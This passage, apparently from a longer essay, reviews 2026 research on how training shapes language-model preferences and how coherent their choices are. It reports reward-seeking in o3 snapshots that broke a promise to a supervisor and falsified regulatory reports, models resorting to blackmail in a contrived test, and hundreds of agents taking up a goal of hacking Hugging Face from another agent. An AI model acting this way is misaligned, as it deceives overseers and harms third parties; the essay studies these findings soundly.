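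Measuring each correction separately makes the theory testable again. Suppose other tasks show that noticing a circular series of trades costs the agent a penny, and that one in ten of its decisions involves an offer of this kind. If the agent still loses £1 each time, its behaviour contradicts the theory.

Even without separate measurements, the theory rules out some behaviour as long as the same figures have to explain many choices. Suppose an agent checks for a 5p loss that threatens it in one decision out of ten. The check must cost no more than half a penny. If the agent ignores a £5 loss that threatens it just as often, the check must cost at least 50p, so no single cost fits both choices. A defender of the theory can say that the second check was harder, and can give every new choice its own cost or mistaken belief. With a new adjustable figure for each observation, the theory can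 fit any behaviour, like the utility function for the creature that twitches.

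## Corrections for how the agent was trained

An agent's habits from training resemble the weavers' attachment to home, which an economist could learn about only by observation. If a model favours whichever option comes first in its prompt, decision theory can show what the model loses by this habit and how a swindler could exploit it. The habit's origin and strength depend on what was rewarded in training and in which situations, what other behaviour would have been rewarded as much, and how far the habit extends to situations that training never covered.

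### What reward strengthens

In GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning for language models, the model attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm makes the model more likely to produce the attempts that scored above the group's average. In the basic version, the model learns nothing from a group whose attempts all earn the same score.

Suppose an assistant that books transport picks whichever of the bicycle and the bus the prompt lists first. If the grader checks only that a booking went through, every attempt scores 1, so training neither weakens nor strengthens this inconsistent habit. The habit weakens if the grader deducts marks for booking the wrong option. It strengthens if the training prompts usually list the better option first, because choosing the first option then earns marks.

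Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a formula for such changes, which biologists already knew as the Price equation. For a trait that anyone can read off the answers, it is:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how much of the trait an answer shows, and T is its average over all the model's answers. ω is the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The trait becomes more common if the answers that show it gain probability on average.

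Suppose a grader scores a model's answers only for correctness, and half of the answers follow a hint from the user. The answers that follow the hint are right 80 percent of the time and the others 40 percent of the time, so 60 percent of all answers are right. If a training update makes each right answer 10 percent more likely, it must make each wrong answer 15 percent less likely so that the probabilities still add up to 100 percent. The share of answers that follow the hint then rises from 50 to 52.5 percent. It would have stayed at 50 percent if both kinds of answer had been right equally often.

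Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking, and they produced it in a small Qwen model. They trained the model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the user passes on another person's suggested answer. They rewarded only correct answers and varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10 to 90 percent. They then tested the model on 512 questions, each with two different wrong suggestions, to see whether changing the suggestion changed the answer. Models trained on suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion.

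Following a suggestion about a sum looks grossly inconsistent, since the sum is the same whatever anybody suggests, but it can help a model that is bad at arithmetic. Guessing among four options is right 25 percent of the time, so the model can double its score by following a suggestion that is right half the time. It might have learned to follow suggestions out of habit, or it might believe that they are still usually right, which would be one of the mistaken beliefs already discussed. One could test this by telling the model that this particular adviser is always wrong. A model acting on a belief should stop following the suggestion, while one with a habit would probably continue.

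The formula closely matched the measured changes, but Soubki and colleagues calculate it from the probabilities after each update, so it accounts for a change that has already happened. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tries to predict the change from the model before reinforcement learning. It multiplies how common a behaviour is by its average advantage under the reward, and by a constant for the training recipe. A habit in 20 percent of answers with an advantage of 0.1 should therefore grow twice as fast as one in 2 percent of answers with an advantage of 0.5. A related formula for the reward itself, with the constant fitted on a single run, predicted the gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. Like Ricardo's 6 or 7 per cent, these predictions give a cause, a direction and a size before anyone looks at the result.

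Training can't reward a behaviour that never appears, however valuable it would be. In the experiments in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), a new action spreads only if enough groups of attempts are likely to contain a success that uses it. Below that threshold, training strengthens what the model already tends to do. Suppose a model notices that a series of trades is circular once in 10,000 attempts. A run with 1,600 questions and eight attempts at each would contain about one such attempt, so the model would probably not learn to notice circular trades even if doing so earned full marks. Nobody can yet apply the threshold to other systems with confidence, because the paper's fit across 13 training recipes predicted a recipe that lay between the others but failed for lower learning rates and new model sizes.

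Training can remove an inconsistency only if the inconsistency lowers the score and the model avoids it often enough for the algorithm to detect the difference. Money pumps are rare in arithmetic problems and coding exercises, so an agent could do extremely well at both and still be easy to exploit in trade.

### Reward and the agent's own goal

Even a clear reward often doesn't determine what the agent does. *PRIOR* (2026) describes three models that were first trained to imitate different examples of tool use, then trained with the same reinforcement learning recipe. All three finished with an accuracy of 66 to 68 percent. But the first model used a tool on about 75 percent of problems, the second on 21 percent and the third on 5 percent. On those problems, they averaged 1.3, 3.0 and 6.3 calls respectively. A forecaster who knew only the reward and the final scores could not have predicted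 these figures.

Some habits do not come from reward. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied versions of Google's Gemini that had learned only by imitating a teacher model's examples. These versions got confused about the date and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test, and both behaviours came largely from the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the behaviours, but deleting the prompts did not. Reading the training data for bad examples would probably not have revealed the cause.

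For the same reason, the reward function may not be the agent's utility function. The finished agent may contain no representation of the reward. In one well-known case, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin at the end of a video-game level, and it learned to run to the right. The utility functions "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" both fit everything the agent did in training, and their predictions differ only when somebody moves the coin. Levine treats a general version of this as a problem for mathematicians: which of the many algorithms that fit the training data does training select?

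A language model may also have learned to pursue the grade itself. A model that pursues its developers' goals and one that pursues high grades behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model believed about the grader. They had a language model write thousands of fictional documents, such as style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts, set in a world where, for example, the grader rewards double quotation marks in code but users prefer single ones. They trained one copy of the model being tested on these documents and another on documents with the two preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared the results.

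Each set of documents has to describe two parties with opposite tastes, because when the researchers described only one in early trials, models tended to assume that the others agreed with it. A shift towards the grader's taste might therefore have been an attempt to please users. To check the method, the researchers also trained models to please a known party, and the method usually identified the right one. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

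They then tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken from early to late in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later snapshots sided more with the grader. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less over the run.

A further test used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, and could then complete its task only by using it. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, the late snapshot broke its promise 87 percent of the time. When they described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished, it did so 9 percent of the time. The early snapshot's figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the effect of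 the model's beliefs about the grader had grown from 16 percentage points to 78. A second task, which involved falsifying regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations for the increase, including that later snapshots are simply better at remembering the documents, and thought none of them sufficient. The small changes for the other pairs of parties support that judgement. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks and patchy on the other two. As a side effect, both versions of the documents made the early snapshot break its promise less often, probably because they mentioned honesty so much.

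These results don't show that reward had become o3's utility function. An agent that cared only about its grade, and was sure what the grader wanted, would break the promise every time under one belief and never under the other. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary between kinds of task. Their test also can't distinguish a model that values the grade itself from one that seeks it for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification. A forecaster needs to know which it is, since the two may behave very differently once nobody is grading.

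### Varied training

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which also has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for questions such as why a long training run would push a model towards seeking reward from the grader. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when reinforcement learning should favour reasoning about reward over behaviour that scores well without such reasoning. It hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

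An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a model can solve each kind of problem either with a trick that works only for that kind or with a general strategy of studying the grader. Each trick starts out 1,000 times as common as the general strategy. Each training problem makes the strategies that work on it 1 percent more common relative to everything else. After 1,000 problems of a single kind, the trick for that kind and the general strategy have grown by the same factor, so the trick is still 1,000 times as common. If the 1,000 problems are instead split evenly among ten kinds, each trick has had only 100 boosts and has grown by a factor of about 2.7. The general strategy has had all 1,000 boosts and has grown by a factor of about 21,000, which makes it nearly eight times as common as any one trick.

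In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking reasoning needs more varied training to become dominant if it starts out rarer, but enough variety can make up for a very low starting frequency. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* puts more weight on the starting frequency, because strategies that are already common tend to increase their lead. The two papers are consistent, since the trick keeps its lead in the example with one kind of problem and loses it in the example with ten.

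This matters for coherence because an agent with ten tricks may in effect pursue ten different things, while an agent with one general strategy pursues the same thing everywhere. If the hypothesis is right, varied training should make agents look more like maximisers of a single utility function, which would support the forecasts that Omohundro and Yudkowsky drew from coherence. But the agent in the example learns the general strategy because it is useful everywhere, whether or not the developers wanted it. That strategy could be pleasing the grader or carefully doing what the user asked.

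### Teaching the expected-utility rule

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tried to teach coherence directly. They took cases from 20 datasets in areas such as medicine, finance and education. In one case, a student has failed every course so far, and the model must decide whether to offer academic support. The penalty is 100 for giving unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to help a student who then drops out. Offering support is the better choice whenever the chance of dropping out is at least 100/(100 + 1,000), or about 9 percent.

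The researchers first asked each model for the probability alone five times and averaged the answers. They then gave it the same case with costs attached, in eight different forms, including buying insurance, placing a bet, and choosing between a certain payment and an uncertain one. The training examples paired the model's own earlier probability with the action that followed from it. The models were therefore learning to act on their beliefs, whether or not those beliefs were accurate.

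To test what carried over from training, Yamin and colleagues left out five of the 20 areas. They also held out the forms two at a time. Sometimes the two were similar, such as betting and trading, so the model had seen nothing like either. At other times, the training set still included a form similar to each.

Before this training, six small models answering without written reasoning contradicted their own stated probabilities in a quarter to a half of their decisions. Training reduced these errors in all six, and the improvement carried over almost fully to new areas. Five models had error rates there within 3 percentage points of their rates in familiar areas, and the sixth did slightly better in new ones. New forms were harder, and models that had seen nothing similar still chose wrongly in 16 to 43 percent of decisions. Models trained to write out their reasoning did better, and three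 of them made errors in fewer than 2 percent of decisions in familiar forms. But on forms unlike any they had seen, three of the six did worse than they had done with written reasoning before the training.

Beliefs showed the reverse pattern. The cost of academic support has no bearing on whether a student will drop out, but mentioning it moved the untrained models' probabilities by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain. Training reduced this effect to between 2 and 12 points in the models that answered without written reasoning. The remaining effect was two or three times as large in new areas as in familiar ones, while new forms added at most 2 points.

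The right size of the allowance for "imperfect coherence" in these models depends on whether the forecaster is predicting their choices or their beliefs, and on what is unfamiliar about the case, so a single allowance would be wrong. A swindler could also use the results, for example by taking a model trained on insurance and offering it the same deal in a form absent from its training.

The experiment trained models to imitate correct examples, with the costs given in each question. The models learned to apply values that somebody else had stated, which is different from having stable values of their own. So Yamin and colleagues provide good evidence that training can produce coherent choice when that is its aim, but we can't infer from this whether training with another aim does too.

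### Influence from other agents

Coherence theorems describe one agent facing a set of options, but many agents now work in teams. Levine mentions a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The goal came from another AI agent, not a human. Testing one of these agents on its own might not have revealed this goal.

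A defender of the single-agent theory could treat a teammate as a source of information. A coherent agent that wants marks should be more likely to cheat after seeing a teammate cheat and get full marks, because it has learned that cheating works. But language models also tend to continue patterns in the text before them, so an agent might copy a cheat whether or not it earned marks. A researcher could separate the two explanations by showing some agents a cheat that the grader rejected. This should discourage an agent that is learning what earns marks, while one that copies may cheat anyway. On either explanation, a forecaster who has tested an agent only on its own has no basis for estimating how much its teammates will affect it, and she needs to know who they will be.

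### Disturbance or main cause?

Mill could leave homesickness out of his first deduction because a weaver who felt none would still want higher wages. Training is harder to leave out, because all of a trained agent's choices come from it, including the consistent ones. An untrained network produces gibberish and has no preferences for a theorem to describe.

This is a reason to treat training as the main cause and coherence as one of its effects. In the arithmetic experiment, the same training process makes both correct calculation and hint-following more common, because both were correlated with right answers. Calling the first the agent's real nature and the second a disturbance adds nothing to the explanation. Someone who knew how often the hints were right could have predicted the direction of the change and roughly where it would be large, whereas the coherence theorems give no reason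 to expect the change.

Nor does selection always favour agents that maximise their own expected reward. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) considers an assistant that can either send a document or withhold it, with many copies running at once. In each round, all the copies face the same circumstances, and the developer discards those that take the unrewarded action. Suppose sending is the rewarded action 70 percent of the time. A copy that wanted to maximise its chance of reward would always send. But if every copy does that, the first round in which withholding is right wipes them all out, and they have less than a 3 percent chance of lasting ten rounds. If a fraction f of the copies sends, the long-run growth rate of the population depends on:

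0.7 log f + 0.3 log(1 − f)

This is highest when f is 0.7, so selection favours an agent that randomly chooses to send 70 percent of the time. Tested alone, such an agent looks indecisive, or indifferent when it has good reason not to be. The result depends on all the copies facing the same circumstances. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model trains on thousands of different problems, so the bad luck averages out and the argument is much weaker.

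However, there is a good case that a forecaster doesn't need to know how an agent was trained. Mill did not have to study how hunger and his parents' teaching gave a weaver his desire for wages. He needed only to know that the desire existed and was steady. Similarly, if training reliably gives agents steady goals, a forecaster can start from those goals and treat the leftover habits as corrections, whatever produced them. This would be a great help with future systems, since nobody knows how developers will train them.

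Some evidence suggests that training tends to produce something steady. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small Qwen model 60 times on questions that were mostly about the model itself, and let it choose its own reward from 0 to 9 with no criteria. The runs began from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but they ended with very different characters, whose stated identities ranged from Llama-3, a rival company's model, to the Guardian Angel of China. Yet each character was largely consistent from one question to the next. This was a toy project, and a consistent character is less than a utility function. The results also show the limit of starting from coherence, since someone who did so might have expected consistency in all 60 runs but could not have predicted what any of the characters would be like.

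Mill required an assumption to be true as far as it goes. One way to check this for a trained agent is to estimate a utility function from its choices in some situations, then use it to predict its choices in situations unlike anything in its training. If these predictions are more accurate than predictions based on what training rewarded, coherence is a sound starting assumption and training can supply the corrections. The small models in the experiment on expected utility would pass this test if the new situations differed only in subject, but many would fail if the same decision were presented in a new form.

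On present evidence, a forecaster does better to start from an agent's training than from the coherence theorems. The habits that reward produces change behaviour too much, and depend too much on the details of the training run, to be treated as small departures from a coherent agent. The forecaster can still use the theorems within limits, much as Cairnes kept the old law of value for workers who actually competed with one another. For the late o3 snapshot, that would mean using the theorems to predict its behaviour on coding tasks from its beliefs about the grader, but not to predict its behaviour on work it believes nobody will grade.

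## What tests of language models' choices have found

A forecaster who wants to use coherence theorems within limits needs to know how far real systems depart from coherence. Several research groups have measured this in language models, and their results range from almost perfect consistency to failure in most tests. None of the groups tested the strongest models of late 2026, and several made the models answer immediately, without the written reasoning that many models now do first.

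### Spending a budget

The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, is economists' standard test of whether someone's purchases could come from maximising a utility function. Suppose a shopper has £10 a day to spend on rice and beans. On Monday rice costs £1 a bag and beans cost £2, and she buys two bags of rice and four of beans. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys four bags of rice and two of beans. She could have bought Tuesday's basket on Monday for £8 and spent the other £2 on more food, so if she prefers more food to less, she must prefer Monday's basket. But on Tuesday she could have bought Monday's basket for £8, which implies the reverse. GARP rules out such contradictions, including ones that run through a chain of several purchases.

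An efficiency index measures how severe the contradiction is, and a consistent shopper scores 1. We count a basket as rejected only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what the shopper spent. We then lower e from 1 until the contradiction disappears, and the index is the value of e at which this happens. Each rejected basket here cost 80 percent of her budget, so neither counts as rejected once e falls below 0.8, and her index is 0.8.

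As Andrews reports, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 tasks of this kind in 2023, with choices about risk, time, sharing with others and food. Its average index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people score in comparable experiments. Taken at face value, that means an allowance of about 3p in every £10. But the tasks had only two goods and fairly few budgets, which gave the model few chances to make inconsistent choices. An agent can also score a perfect 1 without weighing anything up, by spending half its money on each good whatever the prices, because those choices maximise a utility function.

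Later tests found less coherent choices. Andrews cites a 2025 finding by Wen that models complied with GARP substantially less when the prompt told them to act as a specialist, such as a biotechnology expert or an economist. Tak and colleagues tested von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms in 2026 and found widespread violations, though fewer when models reasoned at greater length. Andrews recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions, since it isn't clear that answers given in different roles ought to agree. This avoids penalizing a model for differences between roles, but operators often give real agents a role. A forecaster can't determine how large the allowance for such an agent should be from a score measured with no role or a different one.

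### One ranking plus noise

GARP treats each purchase as final, but a language model may answer differently when asked the same question again. Many researchers therefore use a random-utility model, in which each choice reflects one fixed set of values plus random noise.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted a model of this kind to the answers of 23 language models. Their 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the earth. The language models had to say which of two outcomes they preferred by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options. They assumed that the utility of an outcome varies from one answer to the next along a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ². The chance of choosing x over y is then:

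P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If a kayak has a mean of 1, a horse has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the kayak 84 percent of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted the preferences of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of triples formed a circle, compared with 25 percent for an agent that chooses by tossing a coin. Mazeika and colleagues also compared each model's utility for a gamble with the average utility of the gamble's outcomes. The two were closer in more capable models, even when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, its utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of its utilities for the individual candidates.

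These results suggest making a smaller allowance for larger models when they choose between two short descriptions. The evidence is weaker for other kinds of question, including open questions, which an agent at work faces more often than a choice between A and B. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility a little over 60 percent of the time. That is far better than picking at random, but forecasts based on the fitted utilities would still have been wrong in more than a third of cases.

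Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that a language model's rule for choosing a token already has the form of a random-utility model. The network gives each token i a score uᵢ, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here τ is the temperature, the setting that operators turn down to reduce randomness. We would get the same probabilities by adding a random shock to each score and picking the highest total, if the shocks were drawn independently from a particular distribution and multiplied by τ. At a temperature of 1, if there are only two possible tokens and one scores a point higher, the model picks it 73 percent of the time. Economists normally have to infer such scores from people's choices, but they can read them directly from an open-weight model, whose network anyone can download.

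This match is exact, but it holds only within a single prompt. The scores for one prompt always form a ranking because they are numbers. The formula doesn't require "bicycle" to still score higher than "bus" when the question changes, so researchers have to compare answers to different prompts to find out whether a model has stable preferences.

### The order of the options

Buchanan and Foster tested 12 models on choices between investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely returns vary. They asked the models about each pair of portfolios in both orders and, for most of their tests, averaged the results. On these averages, every model always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and less risk over one that was worse on both.

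The paper's text reports transitivity scores of 0.957 to 1.000, but its full results include a score of 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Buchanan and Foster count only triples in which the first two answers form a chain, so an agent that answered at random would score 0.5. A score of 0.857 means that in one chain out of seven, the third answer contradicted the order implied by the first two. More neutral wording of the question lowered one Qwen model's score from 0.957 to 0.901.

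The models did much worse when the two portfolios were identical. Nine of the 12 scored below 0.1 on an index where 1 means that both labels get the same probability and 0 means that one label gets all of it. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others also changed the odds between those two, although a consistent chooser would ignore it. Economists call this a failure of independence from irrelevant alternatives. The index for this kind of independence ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for the smaller Llama 3.1, which correspond to the odds changing by factors of about 15 and 1.2.

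This index is a poor guide to the size of the allowance. Gemma 4 looks far worse on it, but one extra point of return also raises Gemma 4's score for a portfolio almost 40 times as much as it raises the small Llama's. If we convert the shifts in odds into returns, which Buchanan and Foster do not do, the useless third option moved Gemma 4's valuation by roughly 2 percentage points of return and the Llama's by roughly 4, though these figures are approximate because they come from averages. The allowance is then a band. If two portfolios differ by more than about 2 points in value to Gemma 4, a useless third option should seldom reverse its choice.

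Buchanan and Foster report that order bias appears only when portfolios are identical or nearly so, so a forecaster can't treat it as a fixed bonus for whichever option comes first. By the same conversion, the larger Qwen 3 model's bias towards the first of two identical portfolios is worth about 12 points of return. If the model gave every first-listed portfolio a bonus that large, it would often ignore the returns altogether.

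Mazeika and colleagues suggest that models always pick "A", or always "B", to express indifference when the question forces a choice. In their example, GPT-4o chose whichever option came first when choosing between a car and $3,000. It chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, in both orders. Across many models, treating "always A" as a 50–50 preference also made the fitted utilities more accurate.

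The example fits indifference and incomplete preferences equally well. The test with the egg and the album would distinguish them. If GPT-4o still chose whichever came first at $3,500, it could not be indifferent between the car and each of the two sums, because it prefers more money to less. There would then be a range of sums at which it can't rank the money and the car, or at which order outweighs a small difference in value. Averaging its choices over the two orders gives a 50–50 preference for every sum in that range, which hides the incompleteness that Thornley's argument depends on.

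Differences in risk tolerance need no correction to the theorems, but a forecaster still has to measure them. Buchanan and Foster estimate how strongly each model avoids risk by fitting a value V to each portfolio:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation and β measures the dislike of risk. The estimates of β run from 0.003 to 0.011. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 6 percent and a standard deviation of 10, and another has 12 and 30. A coherent agent with a β of 0.003 values them at about 5.6 and 8.9, so it takes the riskier one. An equally coherent agent with a β of 0.011 values them at about 4.5 and 0.5, so it takes the safer one.

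### Mill against Jevons

These researchers averaged over the two orders, which puts them on Jevons's side of an old dispute with Mill about how to treat deviations from theory. Peart (1995), in *‘Disturbing Causes,’ ‘Noxious Errors,’ and the Theory-Practice Distinction*, contrasts the two views. Mill wanted economists who applied a theory to look for the disturbing causes in each case, so he saw little sense in combining many cases in one average. Jevons thought a researcher could concentrate on the causes of interest and treat the rest as small "noxious errors". Peart uses Mill's view to explain why economists resisted statistics until late in the nineteenth century.

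Jevons's method of averaging removes the effect of causes that push in both directions equally often, but not of causes that always push the same way. In the weavers' example, their claim to relief and attachment to home left a gap of two shillings between the towns' wages. Large orders and bad harvests also sometimes widen the gap and sometimes narrow it. If such accidents typically shift it by a shilling, averaging 100 independent pairs of towns reduces the error to about a tenth of a shilling. But attachment to home widens the gap in every pair, so the shilling it adds remains in the average.

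Asking a language model the same question ten times therefore averages out the random choice of tokens but does not remove the effect of the options' order. Asking in both orders and averaging the answers cancels that effect, as long as the bias towards a position is equally strong whichever option is there. But researchers have to discover that order matters before they know to vary it, so they need Mill's search for causes to design an average that Jevons would accept.

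Whether to use the average across orderings also depends on the purpose of the forecast. The average is right for a company that wants to know what a model will recommend to a million customers, who will list their options in every order. But someone predicting one agent's answer to one prompt shouldn't use it, because the order of the options in that prompt is known.

### One ranking or several

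Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether the deviations behave like Jevons's errors. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks. Two tasks had factual answers: comparing the populations of American cities and comparing the half-lives of isotopes. The other two were judging which of two jokes is funnier and choosing which of two people a runaway car should hit. They presented each pair in both orders and in four wordings.

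Suppose a model's choices come from one ranking plus independent noise of the same kind for every item. If it picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time, it must pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time, because A is further ahead of C than B is. Chawla and colleagues measured how far the models' answers fell short of this minimum. In nearly every combination of model and task, the shortfall was larger than one noisy ranking would produce. Holding the wording and order fixed did not eliminate the problem. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

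If they are right, asking more often won't remove the inconsistencies. But the result doesn't rule out every model with a single ranking. Mazeika and colleagues let the amount of noise differ between outcomes, so the 80 percent rule can fail in their model. Suppose A's utility averages 2 with a standard deviation of 10, while B is always worth 1 and C always 0. B beats C every time, but A beats C only 58 percent of the time. A true circle, like the one formed by the athlete, the executive and the old woman, is stronger evidence against a single ranking. Mazeika and colleagues' model can't produce one, because it always favours the outcome with the higher mean, however noisy the choice.

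Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several rankings and uses different ones for different answers. Suppose it uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B a third of the time each. It will choose A over B two times out of three, B over C two times out of three, and C over A two times out of three. Each ranking is transitive, but the model's most frequent choices form a cycle, as majority votes can when three people each have a consistent ranking.

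Chawla and colleagues fitted up to five rankings to each model's answers. Gemma 4 needed only one for the moral dilemmas, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five. The mixtures of rankings usually predicted answers about new pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the dilemmas and the half-lives. But several rankings don't necessarily reflect several sets of values. In the population task, two of DeepSeek-R1's rankings, with a combined weight of 41 percent, placed Denver third, while its main ranking placed it 41st. Denver is the 19th largest American city, so these rankings reflect different factual mistakes. Chawla and colleagues also concede that they can't distinguish several rankings from noise that affects related items together.

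For a forecaster, a mixture of this kind calls for a set of possible predictions with probabilities attached. If 59 percent of an agent's answers come from a ranking that protects children first and 26 percent from one that protects doctors and executives, a prediction made from the average ranking may describe neither. (Those happen to be the shares that Chawla and colleagues found among human respondents.)

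Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found much less support for mixtures. They tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on violations of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness and care for people's physical well-being. They used 60 sets of questions, one for each combination of model, six levels of severity and two orders, and each set covered all 21 pairs of principles. They read the probability of each answer directly from the models' outputs, so their figures have no sampling noise.

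In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the model's more likely answer to every question. Only eight sets met a stricter standard, which required the model to choose the higher-ranked violation with a probability of at least 90 percent on every question. Six of those eight came from GPT-5.2.

A single circle among the 35 triples in a set is enough to fail it, so an agent can have few circles and still pass only 60 percent of sets. An agent that tossed a coin for each pair would pass about once in 416 sets. If circles occurred independently, an agent with no circle in 98.5 percent of its triples would pass about 60 percent of the time. Circles tend to cluster, so this conversion is rough, but it shows that these results may be quite close to the transitivity scores of Buchanan and Foster.

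The findings about mixtures are harder to reconcile. Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted any mixture of rankings. Every mixture that Chawla and colleagues considered would have passed this test, so none of them can describe the other 47 sets exactly. But the test does not allow for small departures. Suppose a model prefers x to y with a probability of 95 percent, y to z with 95 percent and x to z with 85 percent. In any mixture, at most 5 percent of the rankings could place y above x and at most 5 percent could place z above y, so at least 90 percent must place x above z. This model fails the test although it is nearly coherent. Chawla and colleagues tested only whether several rankings predict better than one, which can be true even if both descriptions are wrong.

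Averaging may explain more of the difference. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, the averages for four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. Gemini's average fitted a mixture, though none of its 12 sets did. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking in the average matched none of the rankings in the individual sets, which is strong evidence for Mill's side. Some changes between levels of severity may be reasonable, because the stories differ. Swapping the two stories also changed either the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 comparisons, which is harder to defend. In one comparison, Grok moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second least bad.

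To predict one of these models' moral choices, a forecaster therefore needs to know the order in which the prompt will present the options. A single figure for "moral inconsistency" would be too large for GPT-5.2 and too small for Grok, and would not show which way either model's answer would move.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

All these tests compare a model's choices with one another. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, compare them with a correct answer and split the error into two parts:

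error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the agent's average result and the target. Variance measures how widely its results spread around that average. Suppose an office needs 100 chairs, and an agent orders 110 on one run and 130 on the next. The average squared error is (10² + 30²)/2 = 500. The average order is 120, so bias² is 20² = 400 and the variance is 100. A second agent orders 80 and then 130. Its average squared error is 650, made up of a bias² of only 25 and a variance of 625.

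Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. The first agent's incoherence is 20 percent and the second's is 96 percent. Averaging four independent runs would divide each agent's variance by four and leave its bias unchanged, so the first agent's error would fall only to 425, while the second's would fall to about 181. Hägele and colleagues saw the same pattern when they averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to science questions. Jevons's method works well on the second agent, but the first agent's error comes mostly from a disturbing cause that still needs to be found.

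Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that came from variance. Difficult questions explain part of this, since they take longer. But the pattern also held between long and short attempts at the same question, which were right about equally often.

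Allowing more reasoning, however, slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. So the length of an attempt may be a symptom of incoherence and need not be its cause.

On easy questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger Qwen3 models than in smaller ones. On the hardest questions, this share, called incoherence, stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Incoherence can rise even as variance falls, so a rise doesn't mean that larger models became more erratic. For example, if bias² falls from 400 to 50 and variance falls from 100 to 50, incoherence rises from 20 to 50 percent. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance as the models grew.

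This incoherence also differs from the kind in the theorems. A model that always gives the same wrong answer in chemistry has high bias, but probably because it has a mistaken belief rather than a different goal. An agent that is indifferent between two wrong answers may alternate between them, and so have high variance, without violating any axiom. Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measurements support this for tasks with a known target, but can't show what an agent will do when it has a goal of its own.

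Bias and variance call for different allowances. We should adjust the forecast for a known bias and predict that the first agent will order about 120 chairs. Variance only widens the margin of error around the forecast, and these results suggest widening it for long tasks.

### Why the scores disagree

How coherent an agent looks depends heavily on the measure, as two simple agents show. One tosses a fair coin for every choice. Buchanan and Foster's method would give it perfect marks for treating identical portfolios alike and for ignoring an irrelevant third option, because its odds never change. Yet if it tosses once for each pair, half of its chains of preferences will end in a circle. The other agent always picks the first option. Its choices don't vary over repeated runs of one prompt, but it scores zero on identical portfolios, and after averaging over both orders it looks indifferent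 to everything.

Training can raise one of these scores while lowering another. When Buchanan and Foster trained the small Llama model towards a chosen attitude to risk, its score on identical portfolios rose from 0.84 to about 0.99. But in the more cautious of the two trained versions, the score for ignoring an irrelevant option fell from 0.92 to 0.80.

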